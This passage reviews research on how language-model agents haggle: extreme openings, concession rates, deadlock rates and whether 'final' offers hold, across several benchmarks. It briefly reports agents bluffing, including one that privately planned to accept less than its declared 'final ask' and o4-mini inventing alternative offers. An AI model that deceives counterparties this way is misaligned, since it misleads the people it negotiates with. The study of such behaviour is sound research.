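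In the MERIT study, smaller models such as GPT-4o-mini reversed their concessions as buyers, lowering their offers after raising them, which people rarely do. A count of turns without a concession would not distinguish these reversals from holding an offer steady. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026) measures reversals separately with a retraction rate, the number of times per negotiation that a broker offers a carrier less than it did in the previous round.

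### Lost deals and average gain

The tournament's 600 listings included 400 feasible cases and 200 where no good deal existed, and Bergemann and colleagues report the deal rates of the two groups separately. An agent that agreed to everything would have a higher overall deal rate (100%) than one that closed 90% of the feasible deals and rightly refused all the others (60%). *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also reports the two kinds of case separately. An agreement can be a mistake even in a feasible case. Bergemann and colleagues' deal rate would count a bicycle sale at 110, even though it leaves the buyer 10 worse off than no sale.

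Deadlocks can hide inside a good average score. Suppose that an agent's gain in each feasible case is its surplus share if there is a deal and zero if there isn't. Adding up the gains and dividing by the number of cases gives

average gain = deal rate × average surplus share in the deals that closed.

Zhang and colleagues score agents on all three quantities. Bergemann and colleagues rank their models by the product.

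In 100 identical bicycle negotiations, each with a surplus of 40 to share, a tough seller who takes 80% of the surplus but closes only 60 sales would gain an average of 0.48 of the surplus per negotiation. A moderate seller who takes 50% and closes 98 would average 0.49. The two sellers would earn similar totals, 1,920 and 1,960, but the tough seller's buyers would earn only 480, compared with 1,960 for the moderate seller's. Failed negotiations would lose 1,600 of the surplus in the first case and 80 in the second.

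By the same arithmetic, an agent might rationally accept many lost deals. Moving from a 50% share to an 80% share raises its average gain as long as the deal rate stays above about 61%. An owner who looks only at average gain would see no reason to intervene until more than a third of good deals were lost. In a game of trading coloured chips, *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) found that statistical agents earned the most by making aggressive proposals that other players often rejected.

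The formula weighs each case equally, whatever its size, so an agent that loses deals mainly on expensive items can have a respectable average gain and still cost its owner a lot of money.

### Checking whether a final offer was final

To test whether an agent's final offers are final, a researcher can find each turn in which the agent calls its price final, keep only the cases in which the other side refused and the agent could still act, and check what the agent did next. If the agent offered or accepted terms that were better for the other side, either the statement was false or the agent changed its mind. If the agent repeated the price or walked away, the offer held. The share of tested offers that held could be called the hold rate.

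A check on whether agents keep to their final offers has to include acceptances. If the bicycle seller calls 95 final and then accepts the buyer's offer of 85, a program that looks only for new offers from the seller would count the seller as firm. The researcher should also exclude final offers made at the agent's own reservation price, because a seller whose limit really is 95 has no room to concede.

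Even then, the test detects a bluff only if the other side calls it. In a transcript from *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026), two agents were dividing $100 for their users, and one asked for $43, adding, "This is my final ask." In its private reasoning, it planned, on its user's instruction, to push once for $43 "before falling back to $41." The other agent then asked its own user whether to accept the $43 or hold at $42. If that user had accepted, the offers alone would not have shown that the first agent was prepared to take less.

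Benchmark designers mostly measure bargaining tactics by counting instances of particular wording. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had pairs of models cross a small board on which players may need each other's coloured chips. The two could negotiate a contract before moving. GPT-5 mini then labelled the tactics in the transcripts, including extreme openings and take-it-or-leave-it ultimatums. When contracts divided points, ultimatums were associated with an average net gain of 7.4 points for the player who could finish the board alone. That player could carry out its threat, so the gain may have come more from its position than from the wording of the ultimatum.

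The labels are also applied loosely. One example of an ultimatum invites the other player to make a counterproposal, while a message headed "My Final Offer" is given as an example of deadline pressure. Wyse and colleagues didn't use the labels to check whether a player kept its word. Bergemann and colleagues' logs could be used to calculate a hold rate, but it isn't one of their measures.

The nearest precedent, *Buyer Commitment in Bilateral Bargaining* (2026), studied human buyers in a Japanese online market, where 41.4% of buyers' offer messages promised immediate payment. It compared that promise with whether the buyer walked away after the seller accepted. The promise concerns payment rather than a last price, but benchmarks can use the same method of comparing what a bargainer said with what it then did.

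### Rules and prompts that change the result

*A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (Benac, Ma et al., 2026) advises comparing results only within one fixed protocol. This advice applies to other benchmarks too, because small changes to the rules can make the same agent look stubborn or flexible.

In free conversation, "Would you consider 95?" might be an offer, a question or a remark about the market. Bergemann and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by giving agents separate tools for sending messages and making offers. An offer made with the tool is binding if the other side accepts it, but it need not be final, since the agent can replace it later.

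Removing the conversation can change the outcome for one role but not the other. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues let copies of GPT-5.2 see only each other's offers, an uninformed buyer's lead over an informed seller fell from 17.8% of the surplus to 9.5%, while an uninformed seller's lead hardly changed.

Results also depend on what the parties bargain over. In Wyse and colleagues' game, contracts that divided points gave the player who spoke first about 60% of them, even when the two players depended on each other equally. Contracts that assigned chips for particular squares stayed close to even. A researcher who used only point contracts would conclude that the models drive a harder bargain.

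An agent that runs out of rounds while still conceding may not have known that time was short. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) compared agents that were told the remaining time with agents that weren't. In its harder scenario, the uninformed agents closed no deals, while the informed agents closed deals in 3% to 5% of negotiations at the three longest time limits. These rates are too low to support a strong conclusion, but they suggest that not knowing the remaining time can add to failures that look like stubbornness.

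Agents in the Yale tournament could end the talks at any time. If an agent quits after two polite rounds when a deal was possible, the result is a deadlock that no firm demand caused. Researchers should therefore report quits separately from expired deadlines.

The risk of an extreme opening offer also depends on when the other side can quit. In TERMS-Bench, agents face a simulated counterpart that never walks away during the first few rounds, and later does so only if the agent's current offer is worse for it than no deal. An agent can therefore open with an offer that might drive a human buyer away, then improve it to one that is no worse for the counterpart than no deal before the counterpart can leave. After that, the agent can hold its position without losing the counterpart, although time may still run out.

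TERMS-Bench forbids agents from taking back a concession. This rule prevents the erratic reversals seen in small models and makes offers easier to interpret. It also makes each concession riskier, because a seller who drops from 95 to 90 cannot go back. A cautious agent might concede more slowly for that reason alone.

In many benchmarks, the agents have no outside option, so they get nothing if they fail to agree. Suppose instead that the bicycle seller has another buyer willing to pay 80. The seller's reservation price is now 80, the zone of possible agreement shrinks to 20, and a sale at 95 gives the seller 75% of the surplus instead of 87.5%. Holding out for 95 is then less greedy, and a threat to leave is more believable.

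If each round of delay reduces a deal to 90% of its previous value, a surplus of 40 in the first round is worth about 15 by the tenth. Stubbornness then shrinks the surplus even when the parties eventually agree, and a deal rate doesn't measure that loss. The supply-chain agents took 2.98 rounds on average when sellers opened, compared with a theoretical prediction of 1.25, and those extra rounds would be harmless if delay didn't reduce the deal's value.

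The system prompt in the Yale tournament recommends aggressive opening offers, pressure tactics and progressively smaller concessions. Every model received this prompt, so differences between models are still meaningful, but the overall level of aggression partly reflects models following the prompt. Zhang and colleagues give their agents only a reservation price to respect and let them choose their own strategy.

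Prompts can also suppress deadlock. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), an agent that reaches the last phase with a pending offer is told that this is the final round and that it must accept if the offer is better than its reservation price.

### When ten rounds amount to one

A game with many rounds can turn into an ultimatum game at the end. Suppose the bicycle seller makes the tenth and last offer, both parties know each other's reservation prices, delay doesn't reduce the value of a deal, and there is no other buyer. On the last turn, the seller can get almost 100, as in the ultimatum game. If the buyer proposes a lower price on the ninth turn, the seller has no reason to accept it, because the seller loses nothing by waiting one more turn. The same reasoning applies to every earlier turn. In theory, nothing that either party says or offers before the last turn affects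 the price.

A cost of delay weakens the last proposer. Let x be the share of the current surplus that a proposer can get with n turns left, and let δ again be the fraction of value that survives each delay. With one turn left, x is 1. With more, the proposer must offer what the other side could get by waiting, so

x(n) = 1 − δ·x(n − 1).

If δ is 1, the opening party's share x alternates between 1 and 0 as turns are added, and whoever has the last turn gets everything. If δ is 0.9, the opening party gets 34% in a game of ten turns and 69% in a game of eleven. The share settles near the 53% of the endless version only in much longer games. A benchmark designer can therefore shift the theoretical split from one side to the other by adding one turn.

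Deadlock returns when the buyer's limit is private. Suppose the seller has a cost of 60 and knows only that the buyer's limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 60 to 140. A final price of p sells with probability (140 − p)/80 and earns p − 60 if accepted. The seller's expected gain is largest at a price of 100, which half of buyers refuse, so even a seller who chooses the best price loses half of the feasible sales.

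*Beating the Pool, Not the Game* (2026) describes a price-negotiation agent that starts at an extreme, concedes slowly at first and may hold back for a "final-counter gambit", in which it demands the opponent's full value in the second-to-last round. In the last round, the agent accepts any offer that leaves it a gain. Judged by its average concession rate, the agent would look like a patient haggler, although its plan may depend on an ultimatum.

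Miceli-Barone and colleagues have both sides submit prices simultaneously for up to six rounds, and they make a deal only if the buyer's price reaches the seller's. This makes the last round close to Nash's demand game. If the bicycle seller is still at 95 in that round and the buyer at 65, they get nothing, because neither can see the other's last price and accept it. With alternating offers, a buyer who had held at 65 throughout could still accept the seller's 95 on the last turn.

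## Do models open with extreme demands, and do they then give ground?

Language models that haggle over several rounds usually ask for much more than they need and then make concessions. The Yale tournament provides the most detailed evidence. Bergemann and colleagues had five models negotiate the sale of ordinary goods 15,000 times. The models were DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and o3, and newer models have since surpassed all five. Each model bought from and sold to every model, including a copy of itself.

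The seller posted a price, the buyer responded, and they alternated for at most ten rounds. The paper's sample transcripts count each turn as a round, so a full negotiation probably gave each side about five turns. Neither side knew the other's reservation price, but both could look up a high and a low market price for the item.

### How high the sellers opened

As a seller, o3 opened at 3.04 times its reservation price on average. The other four opened at between 1.97 and 2.14 times theirs.

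Sellers in this tournament could ask for twice their reservation price, the lowest price they would accept, and still be close to the going rate. For items from Craigslist, the researchers took the posted price as the market high and half of it as the market low. They then drew the seller's reservation price from between 60% and 90% of that low. A seller who asked the posted price would therefore have opened at 2.2 to 3.3 times its reservation price, or about 2.7 times on average. For Amazon items, the multiple could be much smaller. In the paper's example, a hair dryer had sold for between $365 and $430, so a seller asking $430 would have opened at 1.3 to 2.0 times its reservation price.

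Four of the models probably opened near the top of the market, while o3 often went above it. The researchers drew buyers' limits from a wide range that ended just above the market high, so few buyers could have accepted either kind of opening. In the feasible cases, fewer than one buyer in ten could have afforded a Craigslist item at its posted price. Most negotiations therefore probably began as the bicycle sale did, with an asking price above the buyer's limit.

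### How far they came down

The table gives each seller's results in the feasible cases, averaged over all five buyers. It also shows what the model's average opening and average concession rate would mean for the bicycle, whose reservation prices are 60 and 100.

| Seller | Opening as a multiple of reservation price | Remaining room given up per round | First three prices for the bicycle | Surplus share | Deal rate |
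|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 3.04 | 55% | 182, 115, 85 | 77.0% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.06 | 43% | 124, 96, 81 | 72.6% | 91.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.07 | 52% | 124, 91, 75 | 57.7% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.14 | 54% | 128, 91, 74 | 57.6% | 94.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.97 | 50% | 118, 89, 75 | 49.6% | 92.1% |

o3 gave up its room faster than any other seller, and yet its third price for the bicycle is still the highest. It could afford to take 67 off the price in one step because it had started so far up. Gemini 2.5 Pro arrives at nearly the same third price from a much lower opening, by conceding more slowly. The bicycle prices are only an illustration, since real negotiations didn't follow the averages exactly, but they show how a seller can open highest, concede fastest and still get the best price.

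Gemini 2.5 Pro also lost the most deals. Out of 2,000 feasible cases per seller, it lost nearly 80 more sales than o3. Bergemann and colleagues associate those losses with its slow concessions, which is plausible, but the losses also depended heavily on the buyer.

### Who failed to agree with whom

Each figure in the next table is the deal rate over the same 400 feasible cases, with buyers in rows and sellers in columns.

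| Buyer | o3 sells | Gemini 2.5 Pro sells | GPT-4.1 sells | Gemini 2.5 Flash sells | DeepSeek-V3 sells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 99.3% | 99.0% | 98.3% | 97.5% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.8% | 96.5% | 98.5% | 95.8% | 93.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 96.8% | 92.3% | 95.0% | 95.5% | 90.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 91.5% | 87.5% | 98.8% | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.5% | 83.0% | 85.3% | 89.0% | 83.3% |

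Gemini 2.5 Pro conceded slowly as a seller, but it still sold to o3, a capable buyer, in 99.0% of cases. It failed to close most of its sales to DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Extreme openings do not appear to drive buyers away. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the buyer most prone to failure, closed more deals with o3, the seller with the most extreme openings, than with any other seller. It closed almost as few deals with DeepSeek-V3, the seller with the mildest openings, as with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

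In negotiations that ended in a valid deal, Flash conceded faster than the other buyers, giving up 67% of its remaining room per round compared with their 47% to 53%. If the bicycle seller asks for 130, Flash's average behaviour would produce offers of 82, 94 and 98, compared with 79, 89 and 94 for o3. Flash also captured the smallest share of the surplus of any buyer (24.3%) and closed the smallest share of feasible cases (86.4%), while o3 captured 47.2% and closed 98.0%.

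Bergemann and colleagues describe Flash as a cautious buyer with low aggressiveness. Its first counteroffers don't really support that, because they cut the asking price by 37%, the median of the five models. Flash differed from the others after its opening. Its negotiations were the shortest, averaging 5.72 rounds, and the researchers associate its failures with walking away. Possibly Flash quickly got close to its limit while the seller was still above it, and left when another turn or two might have produced a deal. The averages can't confirm this, since the concession rate leaves out failed negotiations.

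The model with the most extreme opening prices, o3, also had the highest agreement rate of all 25 pairings when it bargained with a copy of itself, closing 99.3% of feasible cases. As a buyer, o3 still closed 97.3% of its purchases in the fifth of cases where the buyer's limit was lowest. Zones of possible agreement tend to be narrow in those cases, so o3 did not depend on wide ones to reach deals.

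When o3 bargained against a copy of itself, the seller took 67.7% of the surplus. Bergemann and colleagues contrast this with the nearly even split between copies of DeepSeek-V3 (51.5% to the seller) and conclude that o3's strategy amplifies the advantage of naming the first price. But the split between copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash was even more lopsided, with 70.2% going to the seller, and Flash opened at only 2.14 times its reservation price. A seller can get most of the surplus because it asks for a lot or because the buyer gives in quickly, and the split alone doesn't show which happened.

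### Sellers that gave up too much

In the 200 cases where no good deal existed, o3's bargaining as buyer also led some sellers to sell below their own reservation price. GPT-4.1 did so in 11.5% of these cases, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5%, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 3.5% and DeepSeek-V3 in 0.5%, while o3 as seller never did. The average across all five sellers was 5.0%, compared with 0.4% or less when any other model was the buyer.

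The sellers in these cases conceded past their limits when they should have refused to move. The instructions prohibited such deals and required the agents to calculate their gain before every decision. o3 itself almost never made this mistake.

The researchers suggest that o3 pressured weaker sellers into these losses while stronger ones resisted. DeepSeek-V3 doesn't fit that explanation very well. It captured the smallest share of the surplus of any seller, and o3 took 61.8% when buying from it, but it sold to o3 at a loss in only one of 200 cases. Getting a good price and staying within a price limit seem to be partly separate skills.

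These losses are harder for an owner to notice than a deadlock, because a sale made at a loss appears in the records as a success unless somebody compares the price with the cost.

### What the tournament leaves open

Five models are too few to establish that high openings followed by quick concessions produce good results. Without o3, the sellers' average openings differ by less than a tenth, so almost all the tournament's evidence about very high openings comes from one model. o3 may also have been better at estimating what buyers could pay, or at choosing when to accept. One could test the effect of openings directly by having GPT-4.1 open at three times its reservation price and o3 at twice, then letting both negotiate freely.

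The prompt given to every model also included advice to anchor aggressively, so o3's play may mainly reflect how well it follows that advice. It could bargain quite differently for an owner who writes only "sell my bicycle".

Bergemann and colleagues don't report how often a model called a price final, or whether it then kept to that price.

### Buyers that barely moved

Shah and colleagues found less movement among four smaller OpenAI models (GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini). Each model negotiated 100 times against a copy of itself over the house with a zone of possible agreement from $225,000 to $235,000. The agents wrote freely in one format and exchanged only numbers in the other. The researchers compared the models with people who had negotiated over the same house.

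People centred their offers close to $230,000, the middle of the zone, and the median sale closed there. All four models centred their offers as buyers on $225,000 in both formats. Their offers as sellers centred on $226,500 to $228,000 when the agents could write freely, which is also below the middle.

Shah and colleagues call this anchoring at the extremes of the zone. "Extreme" is milder here than it is for o3, because the seller can accept $225,000. The buyers may also have been following instructions. The buyer prompts printed in the paper, which come from a later part of the study, give $225,000 as the target price. A buyer following such a prompt would arrive at the seller's limit without inferring anything about the seller.

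The sellers made most of the concessions. In free-text negotiations between copies of the same model, the median price was $225,000 for both GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini, which left the seller with no surplus. The median was $226,300 for o4-mini and $228,500 for GPT-4.1-nano. Some sellers revealed their reservation price early, against their instructions, and the buyer then had little reason to offer more.

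Judging by the prices, GPT-4.1-mini's buyer was one of the firmest in the study. Its offers centred on $225,000 and its deals closed at $225,000, so it hardly moved. It scored 0.008 on the paper's rigidity index, compared with 0.64 for human buyers, and Shah and colleagues interpret the low score as over-compliance. But the index reflects only the timing of concessions, so it is misleading for buyers like this one, which make almost none.

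This is the clearest case in these studies of one side holding its opening offer. That didn't have to end in deadlock, because the other side moved to meet it. Shah and colleagues report median prices but no deal rate, so we don't know whether some negotiations did end in deadlock.

They also tested whether the models adjusted to their bargaining position. Six sets of prompts made the buyer or the seller strong or weak by varying the alternatives available and the pressure to close quickly. A weak seller, for instance, wanted to sell the house "come what may" during a recession. A sensible negotiator would ask for less in that position, but the GPT-4.1 models still opened at around $235,000. Models also tended to concede more when they were strong than when they were weak.

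Background information about the house affected the price more than bargaining strength did. In the scenario with a strong buyer, o4-mini's median price was $225,000 when the prompt omitted the description of the house and recent nearby sales, and $235,000 when it included them. That difference spans the entire range of prices both sides could accept, so at the higher median the buyer gained nothing from the deal despite having the stronger position.

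This firmness looks more like sticking to a number in the prompt than making a calculated threat. But when Shah and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to label the tactics in the transcripts, it found that o4-mini bluffed by inventing alternative offers 7% of the time, compared with 3% for people. The researchers didn't check whether an agent that announced a last price later accepted a worse one.

### A buyer that went backwards

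*MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* illustrates GPT-4o-mini's reversed concessions with one transcript. As a buyer, the model lowered its offer from $480 to $475 and then to $450, before returning to $480, where the two sides agreed. The paper treats this retreat as instability rather than strategy, though a person might lower a bid to punish a seller who was stalling. It gives no count alongside the example, so the example doesn't show how common the problem is.

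The transcript comes from AgoraBench, a benchmark with nine kinds of market, including monopolies, instalment sales and sellers with a bad reputation. In every game, the designers set the seller's first price above what the buyer was willing to pay, so the results show only how models respond to an extreme opening.

One experiment raised the seller's opening price for a camera from $520 to $550. The average final price rose by $12.50 with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the buyer, $14.80 with Gemini 1.0 Pro and $5.40 with Gemini 1.5 Flash, so between about a fifth and a half of the extra $30 remained in the final price. When the buyer made the first offer instead, the two Pro models paid less than they did with either seller opening price, while Flash paid more ($485.60). The paper gives no margins of error for these averages, and all three models are now very old.

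AgoraBench also provides the best evidence that steady concessions don't guarantee a deal. In one condition, a fixed rule called OG-Narrator set the buyer's price. The price started at half of the buyer's budget and rose in equal steps however the seller responded, reaching the full budget if the talks lasted long enough.

Most negotiations using the rule nevertheless ended without a deal. In single-item markets with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the seller, six newer models closed 96.4% of negotiations on average when they chose their own prices, and 36.2% when the rule chose for them. The paper attributes the failures to sellers who quit before the offers became attractive. With Gemini 1.5 Pro, a more patient seller, the older buyers using the rule closed 42.6%, and the remaining talks continued without reaching agreement.

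Deal rates still differed widely under this rule, at about 5% for the two gpt-oss models (OpenAI models with downloadable weights) and 77% for Gemini 3 Flash. Since all the models had the same price schedule, the difference must come from what they wrote or how they used their other moves, such as accepting and quitting.

Other buyers received worked examples and a formula for scoring their own results. Some began to use the seller's concessions as evidence. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, wrote privately that the seller had "moved a decent amount" and estimated from this that the seller's cost was closer to $400. In multi-item markets with Gemini 1.5 Pro selling, this kind of prompting raised the average deal rate from 90.3% to 99.6%.

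With the ordinary prompt, the same model planned to "hint I might walk away to add pressure." The designers could have tested this threat by checking whether the buyer left when the seller refused, but the paper doesn't report such a check for threats to leave or for final offers.

### Openings in supply contracts

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max. A buyer and a seller had to agree on both a quantity of goods and a total payment. The buyer knew whether demand was high or low, but the seller knew only that the two were equally likely.

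These prompts contained no advice to anchor aggressively, but they told both agents that the proposer gets the larger share. Agents took turns for at most ten rounds and could not quit. Of 2,160 self-play negotiations, 98.9% ended in agreement, and the other 24 all reached the round limit.

When sellers went first, they proposed 60.5 units on average, almost exactly midway between the 80 units that suit a high-demand buyer and the 40 that suit a low-demand one. Their opening quantity was therefore a compromise that suited neither kind of buyer. It was a poor opening but not an aggressive one, and it helps explain why the talks took longer than theory predicts.

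The study also helps settle whether buyers' opening quantities acted as anchors. The correlation between first and final quantities was 0.911 across all buyers, but only 0.349 among high-demand buyers and 0.310 among low-demand buyers. Most of the overall correlation therefore came from the difference between the two kinds of buyer. Payments remained more strongly correlated within each group, at 0.687 and 0.628, but this could have causes besides anchoring, such as the different delay costs the researchers assigned to the agents.

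Gemini 3 Pro made the most extreme offers described in the study. In negotiations between the three companies' best models, its first offers claimed 82% to 92% of the surplus by proposing an efficient quantity at a price only 4% to 6% above the seller's cost. It finished with an average of 66.7% when buying and 47.9% when selling. It clearly gave ground, but how much is uncertain because the range for its first offers comes from a description of its typical reasoning rather than a full tally. All 1,440 negotiations between different companies' models ended in a deal.

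Unlike the small models in the house sale, Gemini 3 Pro adjusted its concessions to its bargaining position. The researchers varied how much each side lost from delay. As a buyer, Gemini raised its offer by about $7.60 per unit when it lost more from delay than the seller did, and by only $2.10 when the seller lost more. Qwen3-Max raised its offers by $5.50 to $6.70 in every condition.

As a seller, Qwen3-Max hardly conceded at all, because it tended to respond with prices slightly above its own cost and had little left to concede. It kept only 27.3% of the surplus, the smallest share of the three sellers, so its low number of concessions was not a sign of tough bargaining.

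The researchers did not measure whether agents kept to final offers, but they did repeat the self-play negotiations without messages, so agents could no longer call a price final or make threats. If ultimatums in the messages had been an important cause of failure, the agreement rate should have risen. It fell slightly, to 96.4%, and the talks became a little longer. However, messages can also help people and models explain what they need, and losing that larger benefit could have hidden a small gain from removing ultimatums.

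These agents lost much more of the surplus to slow agreement than to failed deals. Their contracts captured 95.4% of the available surplus before accounting for delay, and failed deals made up only 1.1 percentage points of the shortfall. Subtracting the delay cost specified in the prompts lowers the captured share to 66.2%. A real company might lose much less, since models can exchange ten offers in a few minutes.

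### Movement is common, and kept ultimatums are untested

Models usually open high and then make concessions. When both sides refuse to move from incompatible openings, they never reach a deal, so the no-deal rate is an upper limit on how often this happened. That rate was 6.1% across the 10,000 feasible cases in the Yale tournament and 1.1% in the supply-contract self-play. Mutual refusal must have been rarer than that, because those figures also include agents that quit early or ran out of rounds while they were still conceding.

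The ceiling doesn't apply when only one side holds its position. Such a negotiation can still end in a deal that counts toward the deal rate like any other, as the house sales probably did when the sellers came down to $225,000. One-sided firmness could therefore be fairly common without producing many deadlocks. The evidence for it here comes mostly from small models playing against copies of themselves, with a target price that may have come from the prompt.

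The four studies show that models generally concede after an extreme opening offer. None of them examined what an agent did next after declaring an offer final, so a model that concedes freely at first could still refuse to move once it has made a final offer.

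## How often do negotiations that could succeed end without a deal?

When a deal is possible, recent models with several rounds to talk nearly always reach one. Other combinations of rules and models reach one much less often. Across the studies that report a deadlock rate for feasible cases, the rate ranges from 0% to 90%.

### A counterpart made of formulas

When two language models fail to agree, it is hard to tell which was responsible. TERMS-Bench, released in May 2026, avoids this problem by replacing one side with a program. Zhang and colleagues wrote formulas that determine when this simulated counterpart accepts, makes a counteroffer or walks away. GPT-5.2 turns each decision into a message but cannot change the decision. The agent under test knows its own reservation price but has to guess the counterpart's.

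Each agent negotiated the same 1,800 cases, half as the buyer and half as the seller. A deal was possible in 1,200 of them. The counterparts came in six types. Some reacted strongly to the agent's recent offers, while others mostly followed their own hidden urgency and attitude. Some wrote in a tone that reflected their attitude, while others sounded neutral regardless. One type behaved erratically, and another played hardball.

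The twelve newer models reached a deal in 95.1% to 99.9% of the feasible cases, while GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, did so in 52.2%. In the 600 cases where no good deal was possible, eleven of the newer models never made a deal and Qwen3.6-Plus made one, so the newer models' high rates did not come from agreeing to everything.

The table shows seven of the thirteen models, plus a simple script explained below. The average gain counts a failed deal as zero.

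| Agent | Style | Deal rate | Surplus share in closed deals | Average gain | Deals at a price the agent proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anchor-and-hold | 99.3% | 69.9% | 69.4% | 78% |
| GLM-5.1 | Anchor-and-hold | 95.1% | 72.1% | 68.6% | 77% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Balanced | 99.8% | 64.1% | 64.0% | 74% |
| Grok 4.20 | Anchor-and-concede | 99.1% | 60.6% | 60.1% | 79% |
| GPT-5.4 | Accepter | 99.4% | 53.5% | 53.1% | 68% |
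| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | Anchor-and-concede | 99.9% | 52.3% | 52.2% | 81% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Refuser | 52.2% | 36.3% | 18.9% | 34% |
| Script conceding 1% per offer | None | 92.2% | 29.6% | 27.3% | Under 1% |

GLM-5.1 took the largest share of any agent in the deals it closed, but it failed to reach a deal in almost 5% of the cases where one was possible. Its average gain was therefore slightly below Claude Opus 4.6's, although the difference is within the margin of error.

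### Five ways of bargaining

Zhang and colleagues sort the models into five styles by how their offers changed, who accepted whose price, and how much surplus they captured.

An anchor-and-hold agent opens high and comes down in small steps until the counterpart accepts. In one sale, Claude Opus 4.6 was the seller and needed at least 49.6, while the buyer could pay up to 82.6. Claude opened at 88, came down to 83 and later to 79, and the buyer accepted, which gave Claude 89% of the surplus. GLM-5.1, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro bargain the same way.

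Anchor-and-concede agents also start high, but they concede quickly. When Doubao was the seller and moved first, its negotiations lasted 2.1 rounds on average, compared with 5.0 for GLM-5.1. Balanced agents open more moderately. In one sale, for instance, Gemma opened at 75, dropped to 68 to show it was serious, and had a deal by the second round.

GPT-5.4 is the only model that often accepts its counterpart's price, which it does after a series of small concessions. In the paper's example, it needed at least 17.8 for the item it was selling. It lowered its asking price from 55 to 34.9, then accepted the buyer's offer of 29.72. Zhang and colleagues score this as almost no surplus for the seller. That looks like a mistake, because the buyer's limit was 29.7, so the seller got practically all of the surplus.

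GPT-4o-mini was the only model to end talks by refusing an offer. In one sale, its minimum price was 30.9 and the buyer could pay up to 51.6, but it opened at 90. It ended the talks after a single counteroffer, without trying any price between 90 and its minimum, and wrote, "I cannot accept a price below my minimum threshold."

No model changed style when it switched between buying and selling or met a different type of counterpart, but the counterpart's tone affected how well the models did. All thirteen gained 0.9 to 7.2 percentage points less surplus when the messages gave honest clues to the counterpart's attitude than when every message was neutral. Zhang and colleagues think friendly messages led the models to concede too much. Time pressure hardly affected deal rates. When the researchers made the agent more hurried than the counterpart, instead of the reverse, GPT-4o-mini's deal rate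 rose from 53.0% to 53.7% and Claude Opus 4.6's stayed above 99%.

In a version of the benchmark that adds business costs and resale values, GPT-4o-mini walked away from 66% of the scenarios and missed 80% of the profit available, while Claude Opus 4.6 missed 29%. Refusing so often didn't protect GPT-4o-mini from bad deals, since about a third of the deals it closed lost money. In long sessions that linked these deals with a running cash balance, it went bankrupt half the time.

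### Why a stubborn script still closes most deals

For comparison, Zhang and colleagues tested scripts that concede a fixed percentage of their remaining room with each offer. The slowest concedes 1%. If it were selling the bicycle and opened at 130, its fifth offer would still be above 127, which no buyer with a limit of 100 could accept. Two of these scripts would deadlock every time if they negotiated with each other, but against the simulated counterpart, the script closed 92.2% of feasible cases.

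The script reached nearly all of its deals by accepting the counterpart's price. The counterpart agreed to one of the script's prices in only about one negotiation in a thousand. The counterpart's offers also keep improving for the script. With average urgency, a neutral attitude and an opponent that isn't conceding, the counterpart gives up about 26% of its remaining room with each new offer. A bicycle buyer programmed this way who opens at 50 would next offer 63, then 73, 80 and 85. The second offer is already above the seller's reservation price of 60.

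The counterpart is also slow to leave. It walks away only from offers that are worse for it than no deal, and even then it may stay. If the asking price exceeds its limit by a tenth of the permitted price range, it has about an 18% chance of leaving when it first can, and a 50% chance in the last round.

An agent that holds firm *inside* the zone of possible agreement runs no such risk. Suppose the bicycle seller asks this buyer for 95 in every round of a ten-round negotiation with a permitted price range of 100. The acceptance formula gives the buyer about a 36% chance of accepting in the first round, although the buyer would gain only 5, and that chance rises each round. The probability of a sale by the fifth round is about 96%.

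TERMS-Bench can measure whether an agent bargains well against a counterpart that makes concessions, but it provides little evidence about two rigid agents. In the version of the bicycle sale that ended in deadlock, the seller stuck at 95 and the buyer at 65. The benchmark's counterpart, in the buyer's place, would normally have kept raising its offer or accepted 95.

### Who ended the failed talks

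The benchmark's totals imply that GPT-4o-mini failed to reach a deal in 574 of the feasible cases, and that it ended the talks itself in every one. It also rejected all 600 cases where no deal was possible, which gave it a perfect score on a third of the test. That score reflects a readiness to quit more than an ability to tell hopeless negotiations from promising ones.

GLM-5.1 showed a different pattern, closing every feasible purchase but losing 59 sales, about 58 of them because the counterpart walked away. The counterpart never leaves while the current offer is acceptable to it, so GLM-5.1 must still have been asking too much well into those negotiations. The totals suggest that GLM-5.1 lowered a high price too slowly, whereas Zhang and colleagues suggest that strong sellers lose deals by walking away from offers they would have accepted as buyers.

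The script's failures followed the same pattern as GLM-5.1's. Kimi-K2.6's were more mixed, and it ended roughly 20 of its 35 lost deals itself. At most 0.1% of any language model's negotiations ended because the deadline expired.

### When everyone knows everyone's limit

In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested ten models to see whether negotiators agree more easily when they know each other's reservation prices. They found that this depends on whether anyone can respond to an offer.

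One setting is a double auction in which three buyers and three sellers can each trade one item. All traders submit their bids or asking prices simultaneously and cannot revise them. The auction matches the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the next highest with the next lowest, and so on. A pair trades at the midpoint if the bid is at least as high as the asking price. In the limited-information condition, traders know how the buyers rank by value and the sellers by cost. In the full-information condition, they know everyone's exact values and costs.

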